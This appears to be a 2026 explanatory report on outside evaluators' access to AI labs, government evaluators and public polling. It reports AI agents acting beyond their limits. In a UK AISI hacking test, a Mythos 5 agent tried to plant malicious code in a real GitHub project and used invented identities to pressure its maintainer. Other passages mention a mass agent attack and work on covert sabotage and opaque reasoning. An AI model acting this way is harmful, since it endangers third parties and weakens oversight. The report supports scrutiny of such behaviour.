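Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.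 A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies leaking. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (The Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). He also told The Wall Street Journal that he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt his proposal that companies not build models whose reasoning people can't read.

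Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she still had access to the inbox from earlier work and had asked for that access to be removed. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

By this account, OpenAI told two of the three that the reason was their contact with evaluators, but neither believes that was the real reason. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and Balesni calls the stated reason a pretext.

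OpenAI says that all three fired employees broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also told the Journal that it hadn't approved Signal for work, though using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It said that Wang's access to the inbox wasn't a problem in itself.

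The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the first reports did not identify the information or the group that received it. OpenAI has since disclosed little more. There is no public evidence that any of the three researchers gave Greenblatt confidential information or that he passed any to The Information, which he denies doing. METR declined to comment on the dismissals and has since hired Greenblatt.

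Greenblatt's position would have worried some companies even if he had never seen a confidential document. He had publicly urged an investigation of the attack before METR brought him in to help investigate it. He had also drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid making their models' reasoning more opaque, and Balesni had a similar proposal. Greenblatt's expertise made him useful to METR, and nothing suggests that his campaigning distorted its report. An informed outsider could still ask whether his ties to a cause had influenced him, just as they could about ties to a company.

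The dismissals probably made OpenAI's staff less candid, even if the company's version is entirely right. Pilots kept reporting their mistakes to NASA partly because they knew exactly which reports it would pass on. OpenAI's employees know that three colleagues were dismissed over the handling of information, but not what the offence was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute and was relaying what others had told him, so this is weak evidence of how widespread that fear is. He also wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

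In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Mowshowitz estimates that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, though this is one person's impression of a small and opinionated group.

### The argument over editorial control

In September Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

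Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say if it had made major redactions.

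These replies contradict Reuters' sources less than they seem to. A company that gives up its veto over a report can still remove the evidence for a finding if it decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies also feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring embedded staff from working at two companies at once. But an engineer is unlikely to admit doubts about a model to an evaluator while another employee listens. A ban on working at two companies would shrink a very small pool of experts and make it harder to notice that one company is doing worse than another.

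The top-tier terms Anthropic gave METR in mid-October allowed it much more freedom than strict editorial control would. METR's embedded staff also see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see. Reuters reported that only customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design) are off limits.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave.

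Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, whether OpenAI's training encouraged this, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the access it has. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement. Goodfire's debugging work is the least like an audit.

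Apollo's terms are strictest about conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

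Attestation has a fair purpose, because an engineer may be wrong about what happened in another team and the rule keeps a careless remark from becoming a published finding. Letting Apollo disclose a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. The list of approved contacts is harder to defend, because an engineer who isn't on it can't take an unrecorded worry to Apollo privately. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but Apollo may not know the name of the engineer who most needs to talk.

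OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, but it may not redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. They will have privileged access to a few models, including the models' raw reasoning, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks.

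At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was also internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but it could not tell the public.

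The committee is also the final step in resolving disputes. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it may well be tougher than the executives would like, but the terms provide no arbitrator from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It may not screen for the conflicts that matter to the public, because it has much more reason to reject an evaluator with friends at Anthropic than one who hopes for a job at OpenAI. Transluce's announcement doesn't list a cooling-off period, meaning a gap before an evaluator may go to work for the company or one of its rivals. A ban on serving two companies at once might apply to individual evaluators, but it can't apply to whole organisations,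 since METR is embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI.

### Was this the access Altman promised?

In September, Altman promised outsiders access like an employee's. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly taking back.

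OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators. He thinks the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment but plausibly satisfy the White House accord, the promise OpenAI cited when it announced the agreements.

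Mowshowitz is right on both points. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would have trouble doing most jobs. Still, Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details, so it's too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the promise.

Comparing the main arrangements of 2026 makes it easier to see whether the companies' trust has declined.

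| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August | Records that OpenAI supplies, and researchers they ask to meet | A detailed report, with most redactions described |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
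| METR at Anthropic, from October | About what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exclusions | Findings without a veto, and public challenges to redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, code, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with the effect of redactions explained |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Findings on released models only, with notice if redactions mattered |

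The five arrangements show no steady decline in trust. Access depends more on the job than on the date, and the later agreements give evaluators more freedom to discuss redactions than METR and Redwood had in the summer pilot. All five also go well beyond testing a finished model from outside. The clearest signs of distrust are the rules about people, such as escorts, staff screening and lists of approved contacts. OpenAI seems fairly willing to let an organisation publish bad news about it, but much less willing to let individuals talk freely.

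### Why the companies are cautious

Protecting trade secrets explains most of these terms. A company worried mainly about secrets would hide technical details but allow embarrassing conclusions to be published, which is roughly what OpenAI did with METR's August report. The public version includes the finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but omits some raw reasoning, some figures and part of a method. METR attributes these omissions to intellectual property. Anthropic likewise told its employees to share information with METR, with exceptions such as model architecture, which it said had a high risk of leaking.

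Fear of leaks also explains the rules about people, because an evaluator who visits a rival can still remember information that OpenAI redacted from a report. The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals followed a suspected leak about model design, and that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't view the company's intellectual property.

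A trade secret can also be the most important fact about a model's safety. If a new architecture makes a model more capable by letting it reason without writing its thoughts down, rivals would want to know how, and evaluators need to know because their main way of catching deception may stop working. A company can withhold this from evaluators for sincere commercial reasons, but the public is still as badly informed as if the company were hiding a problem.

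Fear of bad publicity is a weaker explanation, though the motive is obvious. The Journal says METR's August report laid the groundwork for the "first great national panic over AI safety", and Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. But after August, OpenAI agreed that it couldn't redact Apollo's findings merely for being unfavourable, whereas a company mostly afraid of headlines would probably have tightened its publication terms. Public pressure may even have helped evaluators, by making a secretive deal more embarrassing than an open one. Fear of publicity does fit two of the restrictions fairly well: the summer pilot's rule on disclosing redactions, and the ban on publishing results about internal models, which keeps awkward findings from the public as well as information from rivals.

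The companies may also fear that findings will reach regulators or courts. California sued OpenAI in about the same week as the November announcement. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The dates don't support reading the November terms as a response to the suit, because the companies were already negotiating over editorial control in early October, and OpenAI was escorting evaluators around its offices in July. OpenAI could have foreseen legal trouble, but nothing published so far shows whether it did.

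The terms give mixed evidence on whether companies are mainly afraid of courts. Anthropic excludes legally privileged material, as any company's lawyers would insist. Attestation would also appeal to a lawyer, because American courts often let an employee's statements about their work count as evidence against the employer. Yet OpenAI accepted a 61-page account of weaknesses in its monitoring and will receive an unredacted report from Transluce. A company mainly afraid of courts would hesitate to have such documents written, since a court could order it to hand them over.

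None of the published terms requires an evaluator to report to a regulator, so there has been little chance to see whether fear of regulators makes companies trust evaluators less. California's plan to send unredacted findings to the state would change that. A company that now lets evaluators write a frank private report might then ask for a shorter one.

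## What happens when a government evaluator takes on security, crime or release-control duties?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can fine an AI company or stop a launch, but each belongs to a government that can. Since 2025, both governments have moved their evaluators closer to security agencies, and CAISI has also come under tighter political control. Companies have mostly continued to let both offices test their models, but UK AISI lost access to one in September 2026, most likely because of a request from the White House.

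### Does UK AISI investigate criminals?

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute's priorities would now be chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also have a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

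The official descriptions of the team mention only research, although its name suggests detective work and MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the institute's wider role as including "crime detection". The press release, the minister's letter in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* and a written statement to the UK Parliament all say that the team will "conduct research" on crime and security. The press release's main example is AI-made images of child sexual abuse, where the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology.

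As described, the team's work doesn't involve pursuing suspects or searching customers' conversations, so it isn't misuse policing. The UK AISI case therefore can't show whether policing reduces trust in an evaluator. A company might still wonder what would happen if a researcher came across a real crime, and the press release includes no rule for that.

The institute's ties to intelligence agencies are closer. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. These ties could create a role conflict. If UK AISI finds a way past a model's safeguards, the company will want to block it, while an intelligence agency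 might prefer to keep it for its own use.

No public evidence suggests that this has happened. The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, so it has told companies about at least some of what it found. UK AISI's ties are also public, unlike the spying that discredited the UN inspectors in Iraq.

Critics outside government objected mostly to what the institute would stop doing. The press release said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed no longer to see bias and discrimination as a priority. His objection concerns coverage rather than impartiality, since an evaluator can be impartial about bioweapons while ignoring discrimination. But people who mainly worry about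 an algorithm denying them a loan have little reason to value its reports.

The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Another government unit made the deal, so it doesn't make UK AISI dependent on Anthropic, but the institute's government now hopes to benefit from a company the institute tests, which is a milder version of Accenture's conflict.

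### The White House asks to go first

The new focus did not visibly reduce UK AISI's access. In 2024, it and its American counterpart had tested pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By the summer of 2026, it could also switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, to see what a model could do without them. The full agreements are not public, so it is hard to say how much access grew.

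In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays the story from Politico, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official gave two reasons: the companies are American, and the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. Both reasons concern national interest and would apply equally to a British evaluator with no links to spies or police.

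Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which Anthropic said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". But UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month.

Anthropic's hesitation more likely came from national interest than from UK AISI's disclosure in August that an earlier Mythos model had attacked a real software project during an AISI test. Anthropic's explanation closely matches the White House request, and OpenAI still handed over Astra even though an OpenAI model had also misbehaved in that test.

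On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had already dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* also relies on The Telegraph. Neither the companies nor the White House immediately confirmed the reversal.

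Even a short interruption gives UK AISI a new concern, because it now needs the tolerance of the US government as well as the goodwill of companies. A British report that embarrassed the US government could put that tolerance at risk, even if the company concerned did not object.

### The test that attacked a real project

The most serious test of UK AISI's credibility came from its own mistake. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, in which AI agents using seven models attacked a simulated network. Staff had switched off the models' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

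In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project would lead to its target. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A student in Texas warned the maintainer but began to doubt himself when two of the agent's accounts argued with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

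This activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed strange traffic on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour of discovering the attack. The institute published its account on 4 August and said it had found no real-world harm.

Much of that account reflects badly on UK AISI. The institute said it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved and had not built live monitoring for the test. Errors in some instructions had led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task by permitted means. UK AISI acknowledged that agents also misbehaved in some runs without those errors, rather than presenting the errors as the whole explanation. It promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

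Other parts of UK AISI's account are more favourable to the institute than the facts warrant. UK AISI called the test a "controlled evaluation" and said it exists to uncover exactly this behaviour. But it had not been controlling the agents for about three days, and the malicious code failed because people outside the institute were careful. The institute also acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

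UK AISI and Anthropic each had an interest in blaming the other, since the attack required both a model willing to carry it out and a test that did not prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. But Anthropic's later assessment also called the model's own conduct severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). A follow-up by UK AISI in October found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Since each side published evidence against itself, their combined account is more believable than either account alone.

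Readers should probably trust UK AISI's honesty more because it disclosed the incident, and its carefulness less because the incident happened. Evaluators outside government have been careless too. Anthropic had reported in July that its models broke into real systems because of a faulty set-up in another outside evaluator's test.

An enforcement role would have made the July incident much harder to handle. If UK AISI licensed models, it would have had to decide whether to punish Anthropic for conduct that UK AISI's own staff had made possible. A severe penalty would have looked like an attempt to shift the blame to Anthropic, while a light one would have looked like an admission that the institute was at fault.

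### Who controls CAISI?

The Biden administration announced the American office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the next year. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI. The Verge reported that its new purposes included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. These aims give it a stake in the success of the companies it tests, so an informed outsider could question its judgement of them even if its scientists ignored politics.

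Companies nevertheless gave CAISI more access. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI plan, so all five leading American developers now had agreements. The new ones let CAISI test models with their safeguards weakened or off, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*.

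A national security mission evidently didn't deter these companies from voluntary testing. They may have had reasons other than trust, since the White House was reportedly considering new AI rules at the time and taking part might have helped to prevent them.

By then the White House had already removed one CAISI director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He started work on a Monday in April and was forced out that Thursday, according to The Washington Post's reporting in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* recounts the Post's report that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked there. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic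 Researcher* (2026), saying it had decided to move in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

Putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models does raise a concern about impartiality, but a normal remedy would be to keep Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. The administration also had no general objection to people from AI companies, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, remained CAISI's head of AI safety. The political dispute therefore explains the removal better than concern about impartiality does. It also gave later directors a reason to worry about how the White House would view a favourable finding on Anthropic.

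Chris Fall left as CAISI director after three months. An official said the post had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), though the department had announced him in April simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release, as Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* reported. Officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The fullest account is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The White House also had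 CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements.

CAISI kept testing models, but by November it still hadn't resumed publishing its assessments, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It is reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But withholding every assessment leaves the public unable to tell a careful evaluator from a negligent one.

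After the halt, OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. It is unusual for a company to ask for a stronger evaluator. OpenAI may well respect CAISI's scientists, whom Transformer describes as some of Washington's best technical talent. It may also have feared that security officials with more control over testing could decide a model was too risky and slow its release. If so, this is some evidence that companies prefer an evaluator without power over launches, though what OpenAI said while lobbying may reflect its commercial interests more than its candid views.

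In the autumn the government changed the office's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while supporters think the link could bring the office more money and attention. With publication halted, outsiders would find it hard to tell which has happened.

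### Blocking Mythos and Fable, delaying GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. To an outsider, this looks as if an evaluator tested a model, disliked the result and had it blocked.

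Transformer's account of the decision is quite different. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but neither appears to have had much influence. Senior officials and the president's advisers fought over the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the pressure on the department to restore access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

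The government's reasons are also disputed. It cited national security, and when Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, linked the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. A published CAISI assessment might have helped outsiders judge whether the danger was real, but officials had stopped those reports earlier that month.

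CAISI never had the power to block a release, so the episode can't show how gaining that power affects trust in an evaluator. It does show how other people's power can weaken one. A company that shows CAISI a fault and a convincing fix gains little if the officials who decide on the release ignore the test, and the fault could still reach somebody who wants a reason to block the model. In terms of the earlier example, V falls and q rises, so the company has more reason to hide the log even though CAISI's own powers haven't changed.

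There is no sign that companies ended their partnerships with CAISI. Financial Express still listed all five as partners in late July, after the restrictions had ended. This suggests that formal cooperation continued, but it doesn't show whether engineers have become less willing to mention faults that CAISI hasn't asked about.

CAISI may have even less say over releases in future. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with three other officials. It coordinates the government's AI work and answers to the president and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force soon announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the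 Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### Testing Chinese models

CAISI also tests models made by its country's rivals, which puts national interest in conflict with measurement. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

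Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation offered no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors and presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. He objects mainly to the conclusions officials drew. A model that is easy to misuse is a real problem for a business that installs it, but this is a different problem from a model built to secretly serve the Chinese government.

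CAISI has since assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though NDTV notes that it has revealed little about how it evaluates models. These assessments matter more now because by July 2026 the administration was reportedly looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that regulation should address security risks and not shield American companies from competition. A harsh assessment from CAISI could serve either purpose, and readers can't tell from the score which one officials have in mind.

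The 94% figure could still be right despite CAISI's tie to the national interest. Anyone can download these Chinese models and repeat the test, but outsiders can't do the same with an unreleased American model. If CAISI publishes enough of its method, its independence in fact is therefore easiest to check in its tests of Chinese models, where it appears least independent. Britain has tried to reduce the appearance of favouritism by instructing UK AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

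### Why UK AISI has more influence

UK AISI has far more influence than CAISI, partly because it has more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer also counts a government loan to CAISI, and estimates that UK AISI has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. The safety reports that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list none found by CAISI.

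British ministers narrowed UK AISI's remit in public, but the institute could still publish a detailed account of its own worst failure within a week of discovering it. American officials removed a director and stopped CAISI's reports. Distance from politicians doesn't explain the difference, because UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law, which makes it easier for officials to remove a director or stop reports, although a draft bill would give it a legal role that includes licensing IVOs.

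The British government may also find it easier not to interfere with UK AISI, because most of the companies the institute tests are American and a harsh report does less damage to British industry. With only two institutes to compare, nobody can clearly separate this advantage from the effects of a larger budget and freedom to publish. But enforcement power can't explain the gap, because neither institute has it.

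## Whom does the public trust to check AI companies?

Most Americans want someone outside the AI companies to check their models, and they prefer independent experts to a government office such as CAISI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of adults said independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). People could evidently choose more than one answer. Slightly more adults wanted the government to write the rules for AI companies (54%) than wanted it to run the tests, so some may accept the government as a rule-maker but not as a tester.

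### The polls and their sponsors

Several organisations that poll on this subject also campaign on it. Fathom proposed IVOs and then asked the public about them, and its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes them as a key part of its governance work. The AI Policy Institute says it will advocate guardrails on AI, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, found that just under two-thirds of adults favour one (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology.

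Other surveys had sponsors with less at stake. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a university, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) from a polling firm that sponsored its own survey, and the Carnegie Endowment's California survey (2025) from a research institute. All three also found broad support for outside checks, so the campaigners' interests can't explain the general result.

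| Poll | Dates and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom | 28 August–4 September 2025, 2,036 people | Trust to ensure AI has "proper guardrails": independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal agencies 42% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025, 1,601 adults in California | Government should require safety tests of the most advanced systems |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Majorities in both parties prefer mandatory standards |
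| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | 89% support required independent review before deployment; 80% support federal power to block a risky system |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | 86% support requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows; 9% oppose |

Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the White House accord. The poll's margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio reported that by the spring of 2026, about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. The state's new law on independent verification organisations (IVOs) only lets organisations earn an official designation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional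 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that no company has to hire one.

### How much depends on the wording

For *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom asked Americans how far they trusted several kinds of organisation to see that AI is developed with "proper guardrails". Independent experts led technology companies by only six points, and almost the same share trusted each "a lot" (22% for experts and 20% for companies). The report nevertheless concludes that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". The option for experts also mentioned "groups representing the public interest", which invites a favourable answer.

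Fathom polled again between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that trust in independent experts had risen to 71% and says the trend is strengthening. But trust in technology companies had also risen, to 61%, and trust in federal agencies to 51%. People may have become more positive about everyone, or the two samples may have differed. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) gives the second sample's size as 2,036, exactly the same as the first, which is either a coincidence or a mistake.

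Poll results also differ on whether the public trusts companies more than the government. Companies ranked above federal agencies in both of Fathom's surveys, but Gallup found that more people wanted tests run by the government than by companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind national regulators and two kinds of scientific body. Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fathom asked about making sure AI is developed with guardrails, which is partly an engineering job, while Verasight asked about a dispute in which the company is an interested party.

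Fathom found that 67% of respondents had a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one, and Kalkar and colleagues add that 70% called IVOs "an important first step". These results are harder to interpret, because few respondents could have had an opinion about IVOs before the interview. Fathom defines an IVO as an independent, expert-led organisation. Anyone who heard that definition first was being asked to approve of independence and expertise, and might feel differently about a firm that AI companies choose and pay.

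Even high support can depend on the choices a poll offers. Verasight reported that 89% favoured independent review and 11% opposed it, with no one recorded as unsure. In Fathom's 2026 survey, 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before use. But Fathom found the public split when people had to choose between verification before launch and faster release with continued monitoring. Support for testing frontier models could also drop if a poll offered a plausible alternative.

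Support for regulating AI seems to hold up after people hear arguments against it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

### Wanting a check and trusting the checker

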